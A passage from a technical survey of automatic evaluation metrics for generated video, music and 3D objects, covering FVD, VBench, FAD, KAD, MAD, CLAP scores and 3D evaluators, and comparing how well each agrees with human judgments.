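The evidence that JEDi agrees better with people is thin. Luo and colleagues report an average improvement of 34%, but they measured it on 24 real clips with four kinds of added damage, which tests reactions to blur and noise more than to generators' mistakes. Raters agreed with one another on 83.7% of comparisons for human actions but only 53.5% for skies. In their test of three actual generators of widely differing quality, FVD and JEDi both ranked the generators in the same order as people did.

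### Why other features help

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance into parts to find out where it comes from. They start from another way of defining it. Imagine moving every point *x* of the real Gaussian to a point *T*(*x*) so that the moved points form the generated Gaussian, by the cheapest possible set of moves. The Fréchet distance is the average squared length of these moves. Each move can be split by direction, much as a walk to the north-east has a northward and an eastward part. The share of the distance along a direction *w* is

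$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^{\top}(x-T(x))\right)^2\right]$$

and the shares along any full set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance.

Lee and Kim made the same two kinds of damaged copy as Ge and colleagues, one steadily distorted and one flickering, from 2,048 clips of human actions. They derived ten directions for appearance from the difference between the originals and the steady copy, and ten for flicker from the difference between the steady and flickering copies. They then measured how much of the flickering copy's distance from the originals lay along each group. For clips damaged by motion blur, with I3D's features, 66% of that distance lay along the appearance directions and 27% along the flicker directions. With features from VideoMAE-v2, a network that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of videos, the figures were 18% and 61%. The two groups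 overlap, so the percentages need not add up to 100.

This explains why FVD rose up to five times as much in response to flicker when Ge and colleagues replaced I3D with VideoMAE-v2. The main reason seems to be how the network learns. When they compared two networks trained on the same videos, the one that learned by reconstructing hidden parts was much more sensitive to flicker than the one that learned from action labels.

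The gain is smaller on a real generator. For clips from ModelScope, an early text-to-video generator, the appearance directions accounted for about twice as much of the I3D distance as the flicker directions did. With VideoMAE-v2, the two groups accounted for about equal amounts, but each was less than a tenth of the total, so most of the distance remains unexplained. Sensitivity to flicker also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. In the tests by Allen and colleagues, a score based on VideoMAE had almost no correlation with ratings of realism.

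A more basic problem remains even if the features are changed, because a set of outputs can move away from the reference set while the individual outputs get better. Lee and Kim show that running an image generator for more steps raised its outputs' scores from ImageReward, an evaluator trained on human preferences, but also increased their distance from a standard collection of photographs.

### How VBench measures movement

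Developers scoring a single clip have to use attribute scores or trained evaluators. *VBench*, by Huang, He and colleagues, defines 16 attributes, of which subject consistency, motion smoothness and dynamic degree matter most here.

For subject consistency, where *d<sub>t</sub>* is the DINO embedding of frame *t*, scaled to length 1, and the clip has *T* frames, the *VBench* supplement gives the score as

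$$S = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{1}{2}\left(d_1\cdot d_t + d_{t-1}\cdot d_t\right)$$

The metric compares each frame with the first frame and with the one before it. If a dancer turns around and the average similarity is 0.98 to the previous frame but 0.90 to the first, the clip scores the mean, 0.94. A dancer who barely moves might average 0.99 on both and score 0.99, and a frozen clip scores exactly 1. Background consistency works the same way with CLIP embeddings.

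To score motion smoothness, the software removes every second frame and uses another network to fill the gaps, assuming simple motion between the remaining frames. The score depends on the average difference between the real and the filled-in pixels, on a scale from 0 to 255. An average error of 5 gives (255 − 5)/255, or 0.98. For a still clip, the network only has to copy a neighbouring frame, so the score is almost perfect.

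Huang, He and colleagues knew that still clips would have this advantage and added dynamic degree to expose it. The software averages the largest 5% of the pixel movements that RAFT estimates, and a clip counts as moving if that average passes a threshold. A generator's dynamic degree is the share of its clips that count as moving. The score doesn't measure whether the motion is good or matches the prompt.

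The first four generators tested on VBench show how the scores pull against each other.

| Generator | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter | 89.7% | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| ModelScope | 66.4% | 89.9% | 95.8% |
| LaVie | 49.7% | 91.4% | 96.4% |
| CogVideo | 42.2% | 92.2% | 96.5% |

Ranking the generators by consistency or by smoothness gives the exact reverse of ranking them by movement. Huang, He and colleagues suggest that a generator can score well on consistency and smoothness by producing nearly static scenes, but VideoCrafter may simply have been bad at movement. *TSD* (2026), which presents a method for generating video in fewer steps, separates the two explanations by altering finished clips. Freezing each clip at its first frame raised all four of the scores that depend on similarity between frames and left the scores for aesthetic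 and image quality essentially unchanged. Shuffling the frames, which destroys any coherent motion, raised dynamic degree from 0.69 to 0.97, so a high dynamic degree can reflect disorder. Because stillness alone raises consistency and smoothness, a generator tuned on those two scores can improve them by producing less movement.

VBench's totals hide these effects. The Quality score combines seven attributes, including those just described, and counts four times as much in the total as the Semantic score, which measures how well a video matches its prompt. *DisCa* (2026), a study of faster video generation, describes a competing method that cut computation so far that its videos blurred or fell apart, yet their Quality score dropped by only 6.3%. *DisCa* uses the Semantic score as its main measure because that score fell much more when videos failed in this way.

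Newer generators also score near the maximum on some attributes, which leaves little room for differences. Inbasekar and colleagues found scores of about 0.97 to 0.99 for subject consistency, background consistency and smoothness across their six generators. In *Generating, Fast and Slow* (2025), VBench's smoothness score barely separated several ways of making longer videos, while a measure based on RAFT separated them clearly. According to the paper, this is because the network VBench uses to fill in missing frames tracks motion more coarsely than RAFT does.

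*Autoregressive View Model* (2026) still reports smoothness and dynamic degree, but it adds a measure from another benchmark, WorldScore, that compares movement inside the region the prompt says should move with movement outside it. This comparison discounts camera movement, which can be enough for a clip to pass on dynamic degree even if its subject stands still.

*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether movement has the right consequences. For a video of a person eating a hamburger, a vision-language model answers questions such as whether the hamburger is smaller afterwards, and the video passes only if all the answers are right. A score for whether objects keep their shape as the camera moves excludes nearly static clips and rewards faster camera movement, so a lack of motion no longer raises the score. Other checks still don't assess the movement itself. If a dog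 should run from one side of an apple to the other, the model checks only whether the dog is in the right place at the start and end. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a video with two dogs, one on each side, could pass.

### Validation on four generators

Huang, He and colleagues checked each VBench attribute against people's choices. For every prompt, they made five videos with each of four generators and had annotators compare all the pairings, about 3,000 comparisons per attribute. They then calculated each generator's win rate according to people and according to VBench, and correlated the two. The correlation was 0.998 for smoothness and 0.82 for dynamic degree.

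Each correlation has only four points, one per generator, however many comparisons lie behind the win rates. The paper also mislabels the correlations as Spearman's ρ. With four generators and no ties, ρ can only be a multiple of 0.2, and ties can't produce the reported 0.998 either. The figures are almost certainly Pearson correlations, which can be high even when the order is wrong.

VBench-2.0 repeats the procedure, again with four generators and the same label, and its published win rates make it possible to check. For human anatomy, which covers deformed hands, faces and bodies, they are:

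| Generator | Wins by VBench-2.0 | Wins by people |
|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | 67.7% | 58.7% |
| Sora | 60.1% | 69.7% |
| Kling 1.6 | 59.1% | 66.4% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 13.1% | 5.3% |

The reported correlation of 95.46% is the Pearson correlation of these numbers. Spearman's ρ is only 0.4, because VBench-2.0 ranks people's third choice first. Nearly all the agreement comes from CogVideoX-1.5, which both VBench-2.0 and people score far below the others. The Pearson correlation of the other three generators is −0.92, although three points are too few to prove much. Agreement is better on other attributes. For example, VBench-2.0 and people rank all four generators in the same order on the shape of objects under a moving camera.

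VBench's validation is also limited in what it can show, because annotators judged one attribute at a time and were told to ignore everything else. A near-still clip is smooth, so people asked only about smoothness should favour it, and the score will agree with them. The same people might choose a clip in which something happens if asked which they would rather watch. *VBench++* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added 32 generators to the public leaderboard and kept the same definitions of consistency, smoothness and dynamic degree.

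### Comparing variants of one generator

The best case for FVD and VBench is that developers mostly use them to compare versions of the same generator. Ge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which FVD reliably tracked training progress and helped to choose settings and designs. Luo and colleagues cite Brooks and colleagues' finding that FVD is better suited to comparing variants of one architecture than to judging realism over long videos. If two versions learned from the same footage and produce clips of the same length, I3D's weaknesses should affect both about equally and largely cancel out. Both versions must also be scored on the same number of clips, and FVD is then highly repeatable. The same reasoning supports VBench, because when two versions show the same amount of motion, the smoother one probably has fewer glitches.

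The argument works only if the change being tested does not affect motion. The two versions of StyleGAN-V differed only in the part that controls motion, and on long videos FVD gave a better score to the one whose motion had collapsed. Close variants may also differ by less than 50 FVD points, the gap at which people in the 2018 study began to notice a difference. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a video generator on driving footage, its videos visibly improved from one checkpoint to the next. Steady improvement would give a correlation of −1 between the score and training time, but the correlation was −0.6 for FVD, compared with −1 for JEDi.

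Methods that make generation faster can also reduce movement. *TSD* applies its own method and an existing one, DMD, to the same original generator. At one checkpoint, DMD's clips moved little and scored higher on the attributes that reward similar frames. *TSD*'s version had a higher VBench total only because the total includes dynamic degree. *TSD* reports the VBench scores so that others can compare results, but its main evidence comes from people who chose between videos without knowing which method had made them.

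## Music: features, reference recordings and listeners' choices

MAD matched listeners' ranking of seven music generators on MusicPrefs much better than FAD did. Huang and colleagues divide the design of any metric that compares generated music with reference music into three choices: the reference recordings, the network that extracts the features, and the formula for the distance. Standard FAD uses the VGGish network and the Fréchet formula but doesn't specify the reference recordings.

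### The reference recordings

Closeness to a reference set indicates quality only if the reference recordings are good. Many papers use MusicCaps, a collection of captioned ten-second excerpts from YouTube. *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (2023) points out that the captions describe many of these excerpts as low quality, and that some excerpts are music tutorials rather than music. *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a fifth of the 5,521 MusicCaps recordings carry a "low quality" tag. A generator can therefore move closer to MusicCaps by adding hiss to its output.

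The 2023 paper offers two replacement reference sets. FMA-Pop contains 4,230 popular songs from 163 genres of the Free Music Archive, and MusCC contains professionally mixed studio recordings. Huang and colleagues used FMA-Pop, then repeated their tests with 7,846 high-quality licensed songs. FAD's average result barely changed, so replacing one decent reference set with another may matter little.

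### What each network can detect

VGGish was trained to classify sounds. It takes in 16,000 samples per second, which can't represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz, so FAD with VGGish misses any fault above that limit. Training on classification also does little to make it sensitive to whether a guitar plays the right notes, as long as it sounds like a guitar.

CLAP was trained to match recordings with their captions, so its features should preserve what captions usually mention, such as genre, instruments and mood. They may miss a wrong note, which few captions mention.

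MERT learned from unlabeled music. Zhu and colleagues' paper on the evaluator MuQ-Eval describes MERT's two kinds of training target. One came from an audio compressor and described the sound in general. The other was the constant-Q transform, which measures energy at frequencies spaced like musical notes, so MERT had to learn about pitch.

*An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (Jeong, 2026) measured how much this training matters. Jeong altered recordings in controlled ways, used six networks to calculate the FAD between the originals and the altered copies, and put the results on a common scale. When the pitch rose by one semitone, VGGish responded nine times as strongly as Whisper, a speech recognition network. Whisper responded most to shuffled or reversed sound and least to noise, probably because it learned to transcribe speech in noisy conditions.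 CLAP was not the most sensitive network for any of the alterations. The recordings were speech and everyday sounds, and no listeners took part, so the experiment doesn't show which changes matter in music.

### Three ways to measure the distance

The Fréchet formula overstates the distance when there are few clips. *KAD* (Chung, Eu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* for *N* clips, so developers can improve a generator's FAD just by generating more music. A variant called FAD∞ corrects for this by calculating FAD at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite one. Another variant, per-song FAD, treats the short windows of one song as a set, so it can score a single song.

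Chung and colleagues replace the Fréchet formula with maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel distance that JEDi uses for video. For clips with embeddings *x* and *y*, the similarity is

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ is the median distance between reference clips. The Kernel Audio Distance (KAD) is then

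$$\mathrm{KAD}=1000\left(\bar k_{rr}+\bar k_{gg}-2\bar k_{rg}\right)$$

where the three terms are the average similarity between two reference clips, between two generated clips, and between one of each. If these averages are 0.600, 0.610 and 0.602, KAD is 6. KAD's expected value doesn't depend on the number of clips, although any single estimate still contains noise.

In Chung and colleagues' test on generated sound effects, KAD agreed with human ratings better than FAD did, whichever network supplied the features. But Modrzejewski and colleagues report that *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (2025), which used features from audio compressors, found FAD closer to listening tests than KAD. Neither result establishes which formula is better for music.

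MAD compares histograms. The calculation has five steps:

1. MERT processes each reference and generated clip. For each feature, the software keeps the highest value that occurs during the clip, which gives one embedding per clip.
2. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the embeddings into groups of similar clips.
3. The software counts what share of the reference clips falls into each group, which gives a histogram *p*, and does the same for the generated clips, which gives *q*.
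4. It mixes the two histograms in varying proportions and measures how far *p* and *q* each depart from every mixture. These measurements trace a curve, and the area under it, called MAUVE, runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical histograms.
5. MAD is −ln(MAUVE), so that lower is better, as with FAD.

Histograms can show differences that a mean and a spread miss. For example, a histogram would show the problem with the generator in the previous section that produced only +1 and −1, because its bins around 0 would be empty.

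On MusicPrefs, MAD ranged from 1.97 for Stable Audio Open to 5.48 for Riffusion, which corresponds to MAUVE values of about 0.14 and 0.004. By this measure, all seven generators were far from the reference.

### Four tests with damaged music

Huang and colleagues chose this combination using tests in which the right order is known in advance. Each test has 11 sets of 30-second clips, usually 5,000 per set, and the clips in each set are more damaged than those in the set before. A good metric should give a larger distance for each successive set.

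- **Noise:** they added increasing amounts of random noise to the FMA-Pop songs.
- **Altered notes:** they took pieces stored as lists of notes and changed each note with a probability that rose from 0 to 50%. A changed note moved by up to six semitones in pitch and 0.2 seconds in time. A software synthesiser then played the result, so the sound quality stayed the same.
- **Short context:** MusicGen small composed music in blocks, with access only to the previous block. The blocks shrank from 15 seconds to one, which produces abrupt transitions.
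- **Less variety:** MusicGen small made every set from a smaller pool of prompts, going from 2,500 down to one.

The table gives Kendall's τ between each metric's ranking and the true ranking, with FMA-Pop as the reference. Jukebox is an older music generator whose internal features can be used for the same purpose as MERT's.

| Features and distance | Noise | Altered notes | Short context | Less variety | Average |
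|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish, Fréchet (standard FAD) | 1.00 | −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| VGGish, kernel | 1.00 | −0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| CLAP, Fréchet | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| MERT, Fréchet | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| MERT, histograms (MAD) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Jukebox, kernel | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Every metric here detects noise, the only damage that earlier studies had tested. When notes were altered, standard FAD ordered about 85% of the pairs wrongly, so its score generally improved as more notes were altered. With VGGish features, five of the seven distances that Huang and colleagues tried had a negative τ on this test.

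They attribute this to VGGish's training as a classifier, which would leave it unable to detect subtle musical faults. Their results suggest this is only part of the explanation. When they used the undamaged synthesised pieces as the reference instead of FMA-Pop, FAD ranked the levels of damage almost perfectly with every network. So VGGish's features do change as the notes go wrong, but apparently in a direction that brings them closer to those of real recordings.

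This can happen because the synthesised pieces already differ from real recordings before they are damaged. Suppose a feature averages 10 in real recordings, 4 in the clean synthesised pieces and 5 in the damaged ones. The damage then reduces the squared distance from the real recordings from 36 to 25. Scattering the notes may make neat synthesised music sound more like untidy human playing, but nobody has tested this. Generated music also differs from its reference recordings, so the same error could occur in ordinary use.

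Better features don't guarantee a good result either. The kernel distance scored 0.96 on altered notes with Jukebox's features and −0.02 with MERT's. The table's scores are also inflated for all the metrics, because Huang and colleagues chose the network layer and the method of summarising a clip that gave each combination of metric and features its best average on these same tests.

MAD did not have the highest average on these tests. Its designers preferred MERT features because using one generator's features to judge other generators seemed odd, and they preferred the histogram distance because its results varied less from one network to another. FAD with CLAP features has the same average as MAD, 0.84, but its τ on MusicPrefs was only 0.14, against 0.62 for MAD, so doing well on these tests does not guarantee agreement with listeners.

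The choice of reference may explain why MAD ranked Stable Audio Open first on MusicPrefs, although listeners ranked it much lower. Stable Audio Open was trained on freely licensed music, and the reference, FMA-Pop, comes from an archive of such music, so the model's output may resemble the reference whether or not people like it. FAD with CLAP features also ranked it first. When Zhang and colleagues used MusicCaps as the reference, MAD placed MusicGen large closest to it and Stable Audio Open much further away. Their prompts and clip lengths also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference.

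### The ETH Zurich survey

*Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey, seems to contradict MusicPrefs. It used 6,000 clips, 500 from each of 12 generators. Each prompt combined three tags from MTG-Jamendo, a collection of tagged recordings. For 100 of the prompts, people compared the 12 generated clips and a real recording with the same tags, in all 78 possible pairs. They chose the clip they preferred in 7,800 comparisons and the clip the tags described better in another 7,800. More than 2,500 people took part, each answering three questions of each kind.

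Listeners preferred three commercial generators, Suno v3.5, Suno v3 and Udio, to the real recordings. FAD measures distance from real recordings, so a generator can't get a better score by surpassing them. With some features, FAD still ranked these three first. The table shows Spearman's ρ between FAD and listeners' preferences, calculated from the published scores, with the sign set so that 1 means full agreement.

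| Features used for FAD | All 12 generators | Without Suno and Udio |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP, version trained on more music | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| CLAP, general version | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| PANN, an audio classifier | 0.57 | −0.02 |
| EnCodec, an audio compressor | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| VGGish | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Grötschla and colleagues conclude that CLAP trained on music supplies the best features. Much of its lead over VGGish comes from the three commercial generators, which CLAP ranks at the top, while VGGish ranks Suno v3.5 seventh. PANN ranks the top three in the same order as listeners do, but ranks the listeners' last choice fourth. With only nine generators left, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

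### Why the two studies disagree

FAD with CLAP features does best in the survey but poorly on MusicPrefs, where its ρ is 0.21. The version of CLAP explains little of this difference, because MusicPrefs used the general version, which still reached 0.79 in the survey.

The range of quality among the generators explains more of the difference between the two studies. Listeners' scores in the survey imply that Suno v3.5 would beat the weakest generator about 93% of the time, compared with about 71% for the best generator against the worst in MusicPrefs. Leaving out Suno and Udio lowers the survey's ρ to 0.56. One study covered only nine generators and the other seven, so chance could account for the remaining difference.

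Both studies tested Riffusion, AudioLDM 2 and the three sizes of MusicGen, and comparing the results for these five generators points to a further cause. FAD with the general version of CLAP ranked them in nearly the same order in both studies. It agreed with listeners on eight of the ten pairs in MusicPrefs, but on only five of nine in the survey, where the tenth pair was a tie.

Seven of FAD's nine reversals in MusicPrefs involve Stable Audio Open or MusicLDM, neither of which was in the survey. The survey did include two other Stable Audio models, and FAD also placed both of those above every MusicGen model. Survey listeners mostly agreed, except that they placed MusicGen large between the two. MusicPrefs listeners placed Stable Audio Open below all three MusicGen models. Stable Audio Open may be weaker than the other two Stable Audio models, or the two groups of listeners may have had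 different tastes.

Nine people made the main MusicPrefs choices, compared with thousands in the survey. MusicPrefs listeners judged sound quality and musicality separately, while survey participants chose only which clip they preferred. Riffusion came last in MusicPrefs but seventh of 12 in the survey, level with the two smaller MusicGen models.

The reference sets also differed, and neither study calculated FAD for the same clips with both sets. The reference may not be the whole cause, however. In *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?*, Li, Liu and Wang (2026) tested Audiobox-aesthetics, an evaluator that uses no reference recordings. One of its scores correlated at 0.48 with preferences in the survey but only 0.04 in MusicPrefs. Part of that gap may come from the data, because each survey clip appeared in 12 comparisons and each MusicPrefs clip in only one. Clip length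 probably doesn't explain the gap, since both studies used clips of about ten seconds.

To separate the effects of the remaining differences, someone would have to score both sets of clips against both references and have the same people compare all the generators.

### Whether the music matches the prompt

The CLAP score uses the same network to measure how closely a clip matches its prompt, without any reference recordings. For the prompt "slow jazz with saxophone", a dull jazz piece can therefore score higher than an excellent rock song. In MusicPrefs, MusicLDM had the highest CLAP score, 0.411, but listeners preferred MusicGen small, which scored 0.314. Across all seven generators, τ between CLAP scores and listeners' preferences was 0.10. Huang and colleagues expected no correlation because their listeners never saw the prompts.

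The CLAP score works better for measuring how well a clip matches its prompt. When survey participants chose which clip better fit the tags, versions of CLAP trained on music came closest to their ranking of the generators. However, Modrzejewski and colleagues note that a requested attribute may appear only because the generator always produces it. For example, a generator that includes piano in every clip will seem to follow every request for piano.

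The CLAP score correlates much less with listeners' ratings on single clips, at least for everyday sounds. In *Human-CLAP*, Takano, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) compared the score with ratings of 2,405 pairs of recordings and descriptions. About four listeners rated how well each pair matched, from 0 to 10. Spearman's ρ between the scores and the ratings was 0.28 for each of two widely used CLAP models.

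Ordinary CLAP training treats every caption as a correct description of its recording, even if it leaves out half of the sounds. Takano and colleagues tuned CLAP further on 1,925 recording-caption pairs rated by people. They gave less weight to pairs rated as poor matches and trained CLAP to bring its score for each pair closer to the human rating. This raised ρ to 0.46. For pairs rated above 5, the range that matters to a developer choosing between decent outputs, ρ rose only from 0.16 to 0.28.

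*RELATE* (2025) trained a separate scorer on ratings of the same kind. The scorer beat the CLAP score in most categories of sound, by a particularly large margin for music. The paper suggests that people readily recognise music and rate its match to the text highly, and that the scorer learned this tendency. If so, the improvement on music is little evidence that the scorer can tell a good match from a slightly worse one.

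Human ratings therefore make the CLAP score a better measure of how well audio matches its text, and KAD depends less than FAD on the number of clips. Neither score measures musical quality, however. The ratings in *RELATE* and Human-CLAP don't cover whether listeners liked the sound, and KAD still depends on its features and reference recordings. The *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) notes that even a statistically significant difference in a distance such as FAD or KAD may be inaudible to listeners.

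### Whole songs

MusicPrefs and the ETH Zurich survey both left out vocals and used short clips. The survey cut longer outputs, such as Suno's, to the ten seconds with the highest average energy. This avoided silence, but listeners never heard Suno's introductions, transitions or endings. Neither study can show whether a singer sounds natural, the words are intelligible, or a chorus returns when it should.

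The metrics have the same limitation. If software cuts a three-minute song into 18 separate windows and calculates FAD from all of them, reversing their order doesn't change the score. MAD keeps only the highest value of each feature, so it also discards when each value occurred, although MERT's features reflect some of the surrounding music.

Comparing songs with short excerpts creates another problem. Zhang and colleagues included two song generators, YuE and DiffRhythm, whose outputs were far from MusicCaps on both MAD and KAD. But Audiobox-aesthetics predicted that listeners would enjoy these songs more than the MusicCaps recordings. Its predictions may be wrong, but the distances could equally be large because the outputs were songs with vocals, rather than because they were bad.

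Modrzejewski and colleagues find no accepted protocol for evaluating full songs, and no accepted measure that distinguishes a coherent three-minute piece from one that sounds plausible moment by moment but drifts. Some of the necessary human data now exists. For SongEval, for example, 16 professional annotators rated 2,399 full-length songs, about 140 hours of music.

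## 3D objects: scoring and tuning through rendered views

Most scores for generated 3D objects are computed from separate pictures, much like music metrics that cut a song into separate windows. Software places virtual cameras around the object, renders a picture from each, scores every picture with an image model such as CLIP, and averages the results. This method works however a generator stores its objects, and lets developers use image models, which have learned from far more data than exists in 3D.

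Older 3D metrics measure how far an object is from a correct one. Maiti, Agapito and Kokkinos (2025), in *Gen3DEval*, point out that this doesn't suit text prompts, since one prompt fits many shapes. They also consider the Fréchet distance impractical, because 3D has no standard large reference set and generating enough objects for a comparison takes too much computation.

### What an average over views misses

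Averaging scores across views can hide a fault. In an invented example, chair A scores 0.80 from seven views and 0.20 from behind, where its backrest has a hole. Chair B scores 0.70 from all eight views. A's average is 0.725, so the broken chair ranks first. Ranking by lowest score would put B first.

Using the lowest score doesn't help with the Janus problem, in which a generator repeats a face on several sides of a head. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a picture of a dog's face scores 0.9, a side view 0.8 and the back of the head 0.6. A normal dog then averages 0.775 over four views, while a dog with four faces averages 0.9. The four-faced dog also has the higher lowest score, 0.9 compared with 0.6, because each picture of it looks fine by itself.

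Colouring can also hide a bad shape. *Eval3D* (Duggal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows a generated plate of chicken and waffles in which the waffles' grid is painted onto a surface with no ridges. The waffles look right in a picture, but the missing ridges matter once the object has to reflect light or collide with something in a game.

Rendered views leave out any part of an object that no camera faces. Maiti and colleagues use four pictures of each object, a quarter turn apart, so a narrow fault between two views may barely show. Duggal and colleagues render 120 pictures, but all from 15 degrees above the horizontal, so none shows the underside.

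### Measuring looks and geometry separately

Eval3D, the set of scores that Duggal and colleagues built, checks whether different kinds of information about an object agree. For geometric consistency, the software calculates which way the surface faces at each pixel, once from the 3D shape and once from the picture alone, using a network that estimates depth. The score is the share of pixels at which the two directions differ by less than 23 degrees:

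$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\mathbb{1}\left[\arccos\left(n_p^{\text{shape}}\cdot n_p^{\text{picture}}\right)<23^\circ\right]$$

The painted waffles lose points because the picture suggests ridges that the shape lacks.

The semantic consistency score is the share of surface points whose DINO features stay stable across all the views that show them. A point that looks like part of a nose from one side and part of an ear from another has unstable features. For structural consistency, another network takes one view and predicts how the object should look after quarter turns. The score drops if the network predicts the back of a head but the object has a second face there.

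Ten computer vision students judged objects that six generators had made from 160 prompts. The table shows how often they agreed with one another and with CLIP, ImageReward (an image evaluator), GPT-4V (a prompted general model) and Eval3D.

| What people judged | CLIP | ImageReward | GPT-4V | Eval3D | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric consistency | 43.6% | 44.3% | 46.9% | 83.0% | 86.8% |
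| Structural consistency | 64.0% | 63.7% | 68.9% | 69.2% | 83.1% |
| Aesthetics | 62.0% | 75.4% | 85.6% | 87.4% | 83.8% |
| Match with prompt | 74.1% | 79.5% | 72.8% | 88.7% | 95.4% |

On geometry, the image scores and GPT-4V agreed with people less than half the time, which may be partly because annotators could declare ties. Eval3D's lead is large partly because annotators judged the same thing it calculates. They saw the coloured object beside a map of its surface directions and judged how well the two matched. The result shows that the score measures what it is meant to, but not that people prefer objects with a high score. On aesthetics, Eval3D itself relies on a prompted general model, GPT-4o, and its lead over GPT-4V is small.

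The structural result is weak. People answered yes or no, and Duggal and colleagues chose the cut-off for each score that best matched those same answers. A cut-off that gives every object the same answer would match people as often as they gave the more common one, and CLIP's 64% may reflect nothing more. Eval3D beat GPT-4V by only 0.3 points on the measure best suited to catching repeated faces. Semantic consistency agreed with people 68.0% of the time. It is averaged over surface points, which can hide a fault just as averaging over views can. It failed on one object with several merged heads, probably because the confusion affected only a thin strip where the heads met.

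Even so, the separate scores reveal differences that a single total would hide:

| Generator | Aesthetics | Geometric consistency |
|---|---|---|
| MVDream | 82.5 | 85.8 |
| Gaussian Splatting | 62.3 | 67.9 |
| ProlificDreamer | 60.6 | 77.1 |
| Magic3D | 51.2 | 94.1 |
| DreamFusion | 24.2 | 88.3 |
| TextMesh | 18.9 | 83.1 |

Objects from ProlificDreamer and the Gaussian splatting generator, which builds objects from many small coloured blobs, look better than Magic3D's but have the worst geometric consistency of the six generators. Earlier studies had rated ProlificDreamer highly. However, high geometric consistency doesn't mean a shape is good. DreamFusion's objects score well despite looking poor, and Duggal and colleagues suggest this is because they are simple and rounded. A smooth lump has little detail that could mismatch its colouring, so a generator tuned on this score alone could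 learn to make smooth lumps.

### Evaluators trained on 3D preferences

*3DGen-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences on a larger scale. Nine text-to-3D generators and 13 image-to-3D generators made 11,220 objects from 1,020 prompts. Forty-seven paid annotators compared 13,680 pairs on five criteria: plausible geometry, geometric detail, texture, the fit between texture and geometry, and match with the prompt.

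They used these choices to train two evaluators. 3DGen-Score starts from CLIP but takes in four coloured views and four images of the surface directions together, so it can relate the views to one another. 3DGen-Eval is a fine-tuned vision-language model that also outputs an explanation with each verdict. The table gives Kendall's τ between each score's ranking of the generators and the experts' ranking, averaged over the five criteria.

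| Score | Text to 3D, 9 generators | Picture to 3D, 13 generators |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.635 | 0.210 |
| GPT-4V, prompted | 0.622 | 0.600 |
| 3DGen-Eval | 0.667 | 0.744 |
| 3DGen-Score | 0.711 | 0.856 |

For text prompts, the automatic scores differ little in how well they match people's rankings. Of the 36 possible pairs among nine generators, CLIP ranks between six and seven in the opposite order from people on average, and 3DGen-Score about five. The two tie at 0.667 on plausible geometry, and CLIP is slightly ahead on geometric detail. GPT-4V does no better than CLIP overall, though Zhang and colleagues tested it on only 40 objects to limit the cost.

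For picture prompts, CLIP disagrees with people on the order of about 31 of 78 pairs, while 3DGen-Score disagrees on fewer than six. CLIP compares every view of an object with the picture in the prompt, but the back of an object should not look like a picture of its front. The score therefore probably penalises correct backs and rewards generators that repeat the front.

Both trained evaluators had learned from other objects made by the same generators. To test 3DGen-Score on a generator outside its training data, Zhang and colleagues had experts compare InstantMesh with the 13 others on 130 pairs. On average, 3DGen-Score gave the experts' choice a probability of 0.780, compared with 0.763 for GPT-4V and 0.698 for CLIP. This measure differs from pairwise accuracy, because a score that always favors the right winner with a probability of 0.6 gets only 0.6. In the main test with picture prompts,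 the OpenShape score averaged 0.500, as guessing would, but its τ was 0.607.

Maiti and colleagues trained Gen3DEval, a vision-language model, to choose the better of two objects from four pictures of each. They trained it on more than 5,000 human comparisons of 13 generators' outputs, and on artist-made objects to which they had added flaws such as floating pieces, visible seams and over-smoothed surfaces.

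On generators and prompts that were not in the training data, Gen3DEval agreed with people about appearance in 89% of comparisons, against 69% for a prompted GPT-4o. On the match with the text, agreement was 86% for Gen3DEval, 85% for ImageReward, 80% for CLIP and 55% for GPT-4o. CLIP agreed with people about appearance in only 17% of comparisons, but this is weak evidence about CLIP itself. In some tests, apparently including this one, the researchers computed such scores with an empty prompt, which leaves CLIP nothing meaningful to compare the pictures with.

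Surface quality is harder to judge. Gen3DEval detected 99% of the surface flaws the researchers had added, but on surfaces from unfamiliar generators it agreed with people only 67% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4o. Maiti and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of annotated surface comparisons, and also describe the model's judgments of repeated faces as erratic. Like Eval3D's, Gen3DEval's rankings differ between appearance and shape. It ranks AssetGen second of eight generators for appearance but seventh for surface, and DreamFusion last for appearance but second for surface.

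### Rewards trained on 3D preferences

Many text-to-3D generators build each object by score distillation. The software starts with a rough shape and adjusts it over thousands of steps. At each step, it renders the object from a random viewpoint, adds noise to the picture and has an image generator predict that noise. The error in the prediction indicates how the picture should change to fit the prompt, and the software adjusts the object accordingly.

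DreamReward adds a reward to every adjustment. Leng, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Score Distillation*, write its gradient in a form that simplifies to

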